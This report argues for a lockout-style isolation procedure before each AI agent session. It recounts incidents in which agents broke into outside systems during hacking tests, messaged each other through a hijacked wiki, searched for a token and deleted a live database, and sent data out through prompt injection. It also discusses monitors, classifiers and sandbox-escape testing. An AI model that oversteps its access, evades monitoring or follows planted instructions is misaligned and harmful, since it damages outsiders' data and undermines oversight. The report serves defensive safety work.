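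Realism is a weak reason for leaving the agents' internet connection unrestricted. Restricting it would have made the exercise less realistic, since human attackers can use the whole internet, but the people exposed to the danger were outside AISI and had not agreed to take part. AISI's sandbox did keep the agents away from its internal systems, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

### Tasks that agents could not finish

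In several incidents, the task was impossible or the agent had reason to think so. The hacking test at OpenAI had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Anthropic's January incident began after the model was unable to abort its exercise. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

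In October 2026, the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and the agents probed the live website of the research organization Epoch AI. They also impersonated staff but obtained no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. According to the AI Incident Database, agents reached the site again in a later, unapproved test, despite a measure meant to redirect them.

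Besides isolation, a pre-session procedure could include two steps that take little effort: confirming that the task has a permitted solution, and giving the agent a way to report that it is stuck and stop. These steps would probably make the agent less likely to look elsewhere for a solution. They would not replace isolation, because AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The first step is also not always possible, because for some hacking tasks nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists.

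### What the disclosed cases leave out

The known incidents are not a representative sample. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed a case. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of earlier agent activity, dating back to at least March 2026, in the public records of a web security service. It links some of the activity on that service to agents that other researchers had attributed to OpenAI.

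OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. METR has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but some, such as faked results, have nothing to do with isolation. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

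Like the factory accident files, these disclosures contain little about when precautions worked. A laboratory whose isolation check caught an open connection would have had no break-in to report. Without records of such checks, nobody can calculate how many incidents they prevent, or compare laboratories that follow a fixed procedure with those that rely on judgment. Readers also can't use these cases to rank the developers by safety, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not.

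These incidents do not measure the risk in ordinary work. Most of the agents had instructions to attack something, ran with reduced safeguards and kept trying for many hours. An office agent updating a customer database has no such instructions, and its usual filters are probably on. But it may start with the kind of live credentials that the agents in these tests had to steal.

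## Isolation and approval in everyday agent use

Many people run coding agents on their own computers, which may hold passwords and keys from years of other work. In 2026, two agents with ordinary tasks wiped live databases. One used a key it found in an unrelated file, and the other used a connection its user had set up.

### The PocketOS deletion

The startup in tianpan.co's report of a nine-second deletion was apparently PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice version of the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting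 a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a key that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. The volume held the live database, and one command deleted it and its backups.

The job did not need that key, an API token that lets a program send commands to Railway. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says nobody at the company knew the token could also delete volumes.

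Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab says PocketOS's token had the broadest of several available scopes. A narrower token would have covered a single project or environment. Both agree that Railway did not make the token's power clear when PocketOS created it. The narrower scopes limit where a token works but apparently not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete that site's data.

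Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and PocketOS's clients had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. Crane's post came out before the recovery, so accounts from those first days, such as OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describe a greater loss than the company finally suffered.

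Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but deletions through the API took effect at once. A Railway employee confirmed this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume another customer lost on April 13. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, where it applies whether or not anyone thought the session was risky.

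When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. The agent also quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. As quoted, the rule covered commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, so it did not strictly apply to deleting a volume. Without the token, the agent could not have deleted the volume, however it interpreted the rule.

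Lockout would have been harder here than it sounds, because an operator can withdraw only the credentials they know about. PocketOS knew about the token but thought it was harmless. Searching a computer for every dangerous key before each session would be slow and unreliable. It would be safer to start the agent in an empty environment and add only the staging files and staging credentials.

Anthropic had already seen similar behavior inside the company. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

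### A live database in place of a test one

In July, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website. The agent wiped the whole database "within 10 mins", according to the owner's Reddit post, quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The post gives little other detail.

Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article from a Russian online security news outlet. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. They connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by the company Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database on its own.

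The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma use a *shadow database*, a disposable database that they wipe and rebuild from the project's saved history of changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated history. Two tables were lost entirely because that history did not include them. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools.

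The agent then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Much of the content survived in backups and other copies, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to July 28. One of the articles it collects says early August, which cannot be right because Antipov's article appeared on July 30.

Prisma wipes its shadow database without asking for confirmation, because that database is meant to be wiped. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma usually creates the shadow database automatically, but hosting services often don't allow this, so the user has to supply an address. The documentation warned users not to supply the live database's address. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version that has no shadow database, but the description of the old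 design matches Antipov's.

The task did not need a connection that could delete live data. The agent could have planned and tested its repairs on a copy with an empty test database, which Prisma could have wiped without harm. A read-only credential for the live database would also have made the wipe fail. Someone would still have had to apply the finished changes to the live site, but that would have been a separate step that a person could check first.

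An isolation check might not have helped the owner, because the owner had opened the connection on purpose, as AISI had when it gave its agents internet access. To help, the rule would have had to forbid write access to live data during this kind of work. The owner also wrote that older models had worked on the same project without wiping anything, but those sessions, like the shuttle's early flights, were weak evidence of safety.

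### How 70 harnesses isolate their agents

Hu (2026) gives a broader view of isolation in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, which examined 70 publicly available agent projects, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. Hu found them through code repositories, references in earlier research and widely discussed projects, and fixed the list on March 23, 2026. Sixty-seven were open source. Hu judged the other three from public technical material, which in one case was leaked source code. AI agents helped find the relevant code, but human researchers made the final classifications. They rechecked 15 projects and initially agreed on 94 percent of the entries.

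| Isolation | Share of projects | What it stops | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Nothing beyond the limits of the user's own account | All the user's files, credentials and connections |
| Process separation: tools run as separate programs | 45% | A faulty tool crashing the harness or using too much memory | Usually the same files and connections |
| Container: tools run in a closed-off part of the system | 31% | Access to files outside the supplied folders and to blocked networks | Credentials in those folders and permitted connections |
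| WebAssembly sandbox: tools get each ability separately | 7% | Use of any file or connection that nobody has granted | Misuse of whatever someone has granted |

In the sample, 62 percent of harnesses had no isolation or only process separation, and neither design would normally have hidden PocketOS's token from the agent. A container would have hidden it if the token's file was outside the folders given to the agent. No isolation level alone would have protected the Supabase database, because the owner had given the agent the connection.

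The percentages describe designs, so they do not show how many people work without isolation. A hobby project counts as much as a product with a million users, and users may switch off a protection or add their own. Hu's sample also leaves out most closed commercial systems.

Hu reports that every project with containers also had a policy engine, which checks an agent's actions against written rules. Among the other projects, 23 percent had one. This may be because developers who take isolation seriously add several protections at once. Hu also reports that 89 percent of projects had both features, which cannot be right because only 31 percent had containers. That error is a reason to treat the other percentages as approximate.

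### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Many harnesses also prompt a person to approve risky actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

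People also approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users do this roughly twice as often, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. These figures come from an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users may be watching the whole task instead of checking each step. According to the study, some of the change may also reflect people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. Interrupting works badly against fast mistakes, such as the one at PocketOS, where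 nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds.

Other users avoid approval requests. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows every Python command allows anything a Python program can do.

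Careful and careless users can approve requests at the same rate, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful user might reject that one and 29 others that are merely unhelpful, while a bored user might reject 30 at random. Both approve 97 percent of requests, but the careful user catches every dangerous one, while the bored user catches 3 percent of them on average. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

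Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic presents this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than individual commands. That may be true, but users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design.

Even an attentive person may not recognize a harmful command. In the Supabase case, the command that wiped the database was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a comparison. The danger came from an address supplied with the command. To recognize it, a user would have had to know which database the address led to and what Prisma does with a shadow database.

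### A test with planted commands

To measure how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

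The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. But fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, since even testers who had seen few requests missed about five dangerous commands in six.

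The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than someone with a real database. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces manual approval. Independent tests are hard to find, and the rate could be quite different for developers working on their own projects. Still, manual approval missed 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands in the test, so it would have to work much better in practice to be a sound main defense.

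The result also affects the choice between fixed rules and judgment. If operators recognized dangerous sessions only as often as these testers recognized dangerous commands, the break-even compliance rate in the earlier cost model would fall from about 73 percent to about 13 percent. The two tasks differ, because an operator decides only once whether to isolate a session, instead of making dozens of decisions, but must do so before the work starts, when they may know little about what the agent will do.

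### Software that judges each action

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the *classifier*, checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user requested. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Cursor has a similar feature. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

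Auto mode relies on a software classifier's judgment instead of a fixed rule. In the test with planted commands, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it allowed. In the cost model, judgment that caught more than 81 percent of dangerous sessions beat even a fixed rule that was always followed, so a good classifier could considerably weaken the case for such a rule.

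In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 91 percent, a range that includes the 81 percent threshold. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

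Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This supports the controlled test but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

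Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves actions himself when the agent's work affects other teams. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may well do better when they review only a few important actions, but the test with planted commands did not measure this.

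Neither human approval nor a classifier is reliable when the user unknowingly gives the harmful instruction. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped this, because the instruction came from the user.

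### What isolation costs

Isolation can take time, but it can also save it. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, confines its changes to the project folder and blocks network access by default. Users no longer have to approve each action inside those limits, and Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 percent. At that rate, a session with 50 requests would have only eight, saving the user seven minutes if each request takes ten seconds. Fewer requests may also help users pay attention to the ones that remain, although Anthropic has not reported whether users reject more of the dangerous ones.

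The main drawbacks of sandboxing are setup work and lost access. Anthropic describes it as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure every new capability and many tasks need a network connection. For example, a developer who wants an agent to install a software package has to allow a connection to the service that supplies it.

Isolation caused other problems in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside it. Isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent. Administrators can now retrieve records of the agent's activity afterward,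 but this does not replace live monitoring.

Even a working sandbox can let data out through a permitted connection. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to reach, were on its approved list. Testing a blocked website would not have revealed this, so an operator would also have to test what an agent can send through each connection that stays open.

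Anthropic's accounts describe these problems but do not give the share of tasks that fail because of isolation or the time people spend configuring it. This is a serious gap because failed tasks alone could erase the fixed rule's advantage in the cost model. Published comparisons of the same tasks with and without a sandbox are hard to find. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25 percent more code submissions, but that figure concerns the removal of approval requests, not isolation, and the teams that adopted auto mode may already have been more productive.

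### The sessions that nobody counts

Lists of agent accidents are growing, but like the factory accident files, they don't record how many sessions ran safely. Crane's post names several earlier failures involving Cursor, and Madden's article collects database deletions by other agents. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user describes losing a Supabase database while using Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's coding program Antigravity. Such reports show that the problem affects more than one developer's models.

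The number of safe sessions is probably very large. One Anthropic study of Claude Code sampled about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and these were only part of one product's use. As with Anthropic's hacking tests, a useful deletion rate would count only the sessions that could reach a live database, but neither the number of deletions nor the number of such sessions is public.

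Many harnesses could not supply these numbers. In Hu's sample, 40 percent of projects kept no record of security events and 35 percent kept only basic text logs. Another 20 percent recorded who did what and when, and the remaining 5 percent also made the records hard to alter without detection.

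## A lockout procedure for agent sessions, compared with the rules now in use

In both database deletions, an agent had access that its job did not need. A session procedure modeled on lockout would find and remove such access before the agent starts.

| Step | On a machine | In an agent session |
|---|---|---|
| List | Identify every energy source | List every connection, credential and service the agent could reach |
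| Remove | Open the disconnects and close the valves | Withdraw whatever the task does not need |
| Block | Padlock the disconnects and valves | Block all other routes from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change the settings |
| Clear leftovers | Release stored energy | Cancel cached keys and old logins, and stop background programs |
| Test | Try to start the machine | Try the blocked connections and the canceled credentials |
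| Run | Do the repair | Start the agent, and stop and retest if it needs more access |
| Restore | The lock's owner removes it | Temporary credentials expire, and only a named person restores other access |

The list has to include services that can reach further than the agent can, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents used to get online. It should also cover combinations of tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of a tool that reads sensitive data and another that sends messages outside the company. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they can leak data.

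Leftover access is like pressure trapped in a hydraulic line. Deleting a file that contains a key does not cancel the key, which someone may have copied elsewhere. OpenAI's guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. A token the agent passed to another service may still work after the agent stops, and revoking a token may not stop work already under way.

Jing and colleagues describe attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory, where they can influence the agent after the conversation has ended. An operator who reuses an agent should therefore clear or review its memory first.

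### Preparing a database migration

A *migration* changes a database's structure and moves the existing data into the new form. Suppose a retailer keeps each customer's address in one column and wants separate columns for street, city and postcode. The table has records for two million customers, and a coding agent will write the migration.

The operator lists what the agent could reach from a developer's laptop:

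- the service that runs the model
- the code repository
- a service for downloading software packages
- the test database
- the live database, through a password in a settings file
- the company's cloud account, through a login cached last week
- the staff chat system

The task needs the first four. The operator installs the packages in advance, which leaves three connections. The agent needs to know how customers write their addresses, since some will have left out the postcode or put the city first. The operator therefore fills the test database with invented addresses in the same variety of formats as the real ones.

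The agent will run in a new container that holds the project's code but not the settings file or the developer's personal folders. A firewall outside the container allows only the three connections. A small program, also outside, adds the model service's key to each request so that the agent never holds it. The agent's repository credential lets it upload changes to one branch, a separate version of the code that a person must merge into the main one. The operator also cancels the cached cloud login in case the project's files contain a copy.

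Then the operator tests the isolation.

| Attempt | Made from | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Open an outside website | Inside the container | Fails |
| Connect to the live database | Inside the container | Fails |
| Use the canceled cloud login | A computer that can reach the cloud service | The service rejects it |
| Upload a change to the main branch | Inside the container | The repository rejects it |
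| Upload a change to the agent's branch | Inside the container | Works, without starting any job that has live credentials |
| Read the test database | Inside the container | Works |

The operator has to try the cloud login from outside the container, because inside it would fail for lack of a network connection even if the login still worked. The test also needs attempts that should succeed, because a broken test program would report that every connection had failed and make any sandbox look sealed. The fifth attempt checks for a less obvious route to the live database, through the automated jobs that many companies run whenever someone uploads code. A job with the database's password could run the migration on real customers' data.

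The agent writes the migration and a script to reverse it, and tries both on the test database. Partway through, it reports that a table of past orders is missing. The operator stops the session, adds a made-up version of the table, repeats the tests and starts again. OpenAI's guide similarly advises operators to pause for a new decision when a task outgrows its original scope, instead of quietly widening the agent's access.

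When the agent finishes, its credentials expire. A named database administrator reads the migration, runs it on a fresh copy, backs up the live database and applies the change with a credential the agent never had.

The procedure cannot guarantee a safe migration. The script leaves the sandbox by design, and a faulty one could damage the live database as badly as an agent with the password could. But the administrator can examine and rehearse one finished script, which is much easier than judging dozens of commands while the agent works. The administrator can also reuse most of the preparation, such as the firewall list and the program that generates fake addresses, for the next migration.

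### Anthropic's rules for hacking tests

The existing rules closest to this procedure are in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After its models broke into real companies, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, hacking tests must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. Testers keep the keys for that service outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation.

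But one evaluation can include thousands of runs. A tester could verify the sandbox once, start a thousand sessions, and miss a setting that somebody changed after the first session. Full lockout would require a check before each session, which software could probably do in seconds.

Anthropic also goes further than lockout by having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration before an evaluation and then try to escape. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, and the sandbox has no internet access during it and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Testers also confirm that each task can be solved in principle.

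Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open by mistake, the claim is false, and a model that gets online may conclude that the systems it finds are simulated. Like a warning tag in a lockout procedure, an instruction can't block access, but a well-worded one is useful if the isolation fails because it still applies.

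During each run, a monitor compares the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with the permitted scope. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic concluded that it needed several layers of defense but had relied largely on one, the configuration of the environment.

The practices apply to partners who run hacking tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them internally. They do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. If a test requires internet access, Anthropic and the tester try to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This exception depends on judgment and covers the tests where isolation protects outsiders least.

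### OpenAI's rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI's most specific new rule covers what staff do after an alert. Its monitoring system uses small detectors to examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

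Like lockout, this rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue. It is still slow, because an agent could keep working for an hour if both steps took the full time allowed. An hour's delay would probably still have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but it would have been far too long to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run it had held back until new safety and security requirements were in place. This is similar to a mechanic checking a machine before removing the lock, although OpenAI both set the requirements and decided it had met them.

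Even for models in its monitoring program, OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation only if the customer's software uses the Responses interface and preserves context between requests in certain ways. For other Responses requests, the system can send an alert but does not stop the conversation. It does not monitor requests through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply there. Whether a customer's agent has an emergency stop can therefore depend on a programming choice unrelated to risk.

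### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent may have in any one session. Its purpose is to prevent the worst effects of prompt injection. An agent working on its own may have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input from sources that nobody has reason to trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

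Meta's main example is an agent that manages email. An attacker sends it a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's private mail. The attack works only if the agent reads the message, has access to private mail and can send mail to the attacker. The agent's developer can stop the attack by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, denying it access to private mail, or having a person check each message before the agent sends it.

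If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate its actions. An agent can also switch properties during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems.

The rule restricts only one of the eight possible combinations of the three properties, which makes it easy to apply but also permissive. An agent that only summarizes web pages could hold a password for reading the customer database, as long as it could not change or send anything. Lockout would remove the password because the task does not require it.

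The agents in both database deletions would probably have complied with the Rule of Two. They had sensitive access and could make changes, but the published accounts give no sign that they were following text from an untrusted source. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. It also warns that users may approve requests without thinking, which would seriously weaken the supervision the rule requires for the most dangerous combination.

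### Agents that operate equipment

Agents also control laboratory instruments, and a wrong command can break hardware or hurt someone. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (September 2026), from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research center in Illinois, proposes building physical limits into the agent's tools instead of relying on the agent to respect them. An agent would need exclusive control of an instrument before moving it, so that two programs could not send conflicting commands. An operator could still override the agent immediately. The tools would accept only approved kinds of commands and limit how quickly the agent could send them.

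Under the proposals, the harness should offer a mode in which the operator approves each irreversible action, and an agent's memory of an earlier approval is no substitute for an authorization record. Similarly, a mechanic who remembers locking a machine yesterday would have to check that the lock is still there.

These measures would not make it safe to reach into an instrument. Anyone servicing it would still need to lock out its power, because an operator's override, like a stop button, acts only through a control system.

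Anthropic is developing the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate devices such as microscopes and robotic arms. Each device has a driver, a program that translates an agent's commands and produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce.

Some of the information in that file comes from the device's users, who write it in ordinary language or answer an agent's questions. If they forget a hazard, the file may omit it, just as the written procedure for the debarker omitted the trapped air. The standard could make limits easier to find and apply consistently, but somebody still has to test whether they are correct.

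The standard became available as a research preview in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is helping manufacturers add it to existing products. Anthropic says that agents' physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to help Claude recognize that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations during the preview.

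### Government guidance

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). Several of its recommendations match steps in the session procedure. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organizations to give each agent the minimum access for its task, use credentials that expire when the job ends, and isolate agents where possible. It also says that agents should not be able to alter the logs, and that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

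Other recommendations depend on an estimate of risk. Organizations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before deleting critical records. They should also start with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access gradually. Gradual expansion is reasonable if each step is based on deliberate tests, but organizations that rely on a run of sessions without incidents could repeat NASA's mistake of treating past success as proof of safety.

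Later guidance makes similar recommendations. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). Canadian federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting damage followed in December, according to *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026).

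The US has concentrated on laboratories. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes voluntary guidance from agencies led by CISA and the NSA as the most detailed federal advice so far on securing sandboxes for model tests. The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) are also voluntary, and are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

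One of the ten is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work after an incident. This resembles an isolation check, but lockout requires the check before anything has gone wrong. The document also defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did, so a prompt injection would not count, even though it could cause the same harm.

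### Which rules cover every session

Most of these rules are fixed where they apply, but whether they apply often depends on how capable the model is or how dangerous the work seems.

| Rule | Work covered | What triggers the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's isolation check | Hacking tests with reduced safeguards | The start of each evaluation |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of tools by Astra models | The model's capability and the type of work |
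| OpenAI's 30-minute pause | Monitored work | A severe alert that staff cannot show to be false |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Every agent session | Having all three properties |
| Advanced Photon Source proposals | Agents that operate instruments | Every command, with optional approval for irreversible actions |
| Model Hardware Standard | Devices with a suitable driver | The safety limits set for the device |
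| Joint guidance from May | Agents in any organization | Minimum access for all agents; other controls depend on estimated risk |
| US practices from October | Mainly training and testing of highly capable agents | Preparation beforehand; renewed containment checks after an incident |

Meta's rule and the joint guidance apply to ordinary office work, but neither requires testing the isolation before each session. Anthropic requires testing, but only for a narrow and unusually dangerous kind of work.

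Such tiers are reasonable because hacking tests reward persistence and often run without the usual safeguards. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. If the danger in the earlier cost model fell by a factor of 100, the expected loss per session would drop from 100 to 1, well below the isolation cost of 20. However, OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure during hacking tasks, whereas an agent in ordinary use can wipe a database by mistake with credentials it already has.

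Strict precautions are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. In its guide for companies, OpenAI also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users toward tools with less oversight.

A tier based on a model's capability is still a fixed rule, because someone classifies the model in advance and the operator does not reconsider the classification before each session. But a model can be dangerous before it is classified that way. OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all Astra's tool use only after determining on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Any earlier sessions outside training and testing came under a weaker rule, even if the model was just as capable.

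It is better to base a tier on what an agent can reach, because an operator can test that. OpenAI's guide uses the term *maximum completed effect* for the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone else has to make a decision. The isolated migration agent can at most ruin a test database and make a bad proposal, but with the live password it can damage two million customers' records, even though the task has the same name in both cases.

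But an operator cannot know that a session belongs in the lightest tier without listing what the agent can access and testing the isolation. Every session should therefore include both steps, preferably done by software. Closer monitoring, tests that try to break out of the sandbox, and a second person's approval could be limited to sessions with live data, outside connections or reduced safeguards.

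### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

**An agent can search for another way out.** If one connection is blocked, it may try others. Trapped air can move a part unexpectedly, but it does not search for an open valve. Laboratories also run agents many times. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance of escaping a sandbox that passed its check, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs would be about 63 percent. If the agents can share what they find, one escape may allow the others to escape too.

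Having a model attack the sandbox beforehand helps only partly, because the result depends on that model's skill and effort. Testers should repeat the attack whenever they use a more capable model. Several layers of isolation also help if they do not share the same flaw. OpenAI now aims to arrange its networks so that one compromised service is not enough to give an agent internet access.

Simple mistakes also remain a large part of the problem. Anthropic searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's standard sandbox system. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. A routine check is well suited to finding such errors, even if it would miss a new and ingenious escape.

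**A mechanic who skips lockout risks their own hand, but an operator who skips isolating an agent session may put other people's data at risk.** The law firm Lowenstein points out that Anthropic held the main evidence of its models' intrusions, so at least some victims learned of them only when Anthropic told them. The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance recommends contacting affected parties and notifying the government, but compliance is voluntary.

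This difference weakens an operator's incentive both to follow the procedure and to judge risks carefully, so it is a poor argument for replacing the procedure with judgment. Factory records suggest that self-interest was never enough, since many workers died on machines they could have locked out. A better response is to give the key to someone who does not benefit from starting the session quickly. Lowenstein also suggests that companies check whether their contracts entitle them to be notified when an incident in a supplier's systems reaches their own. That would not help a victim with no connection to the supplier.

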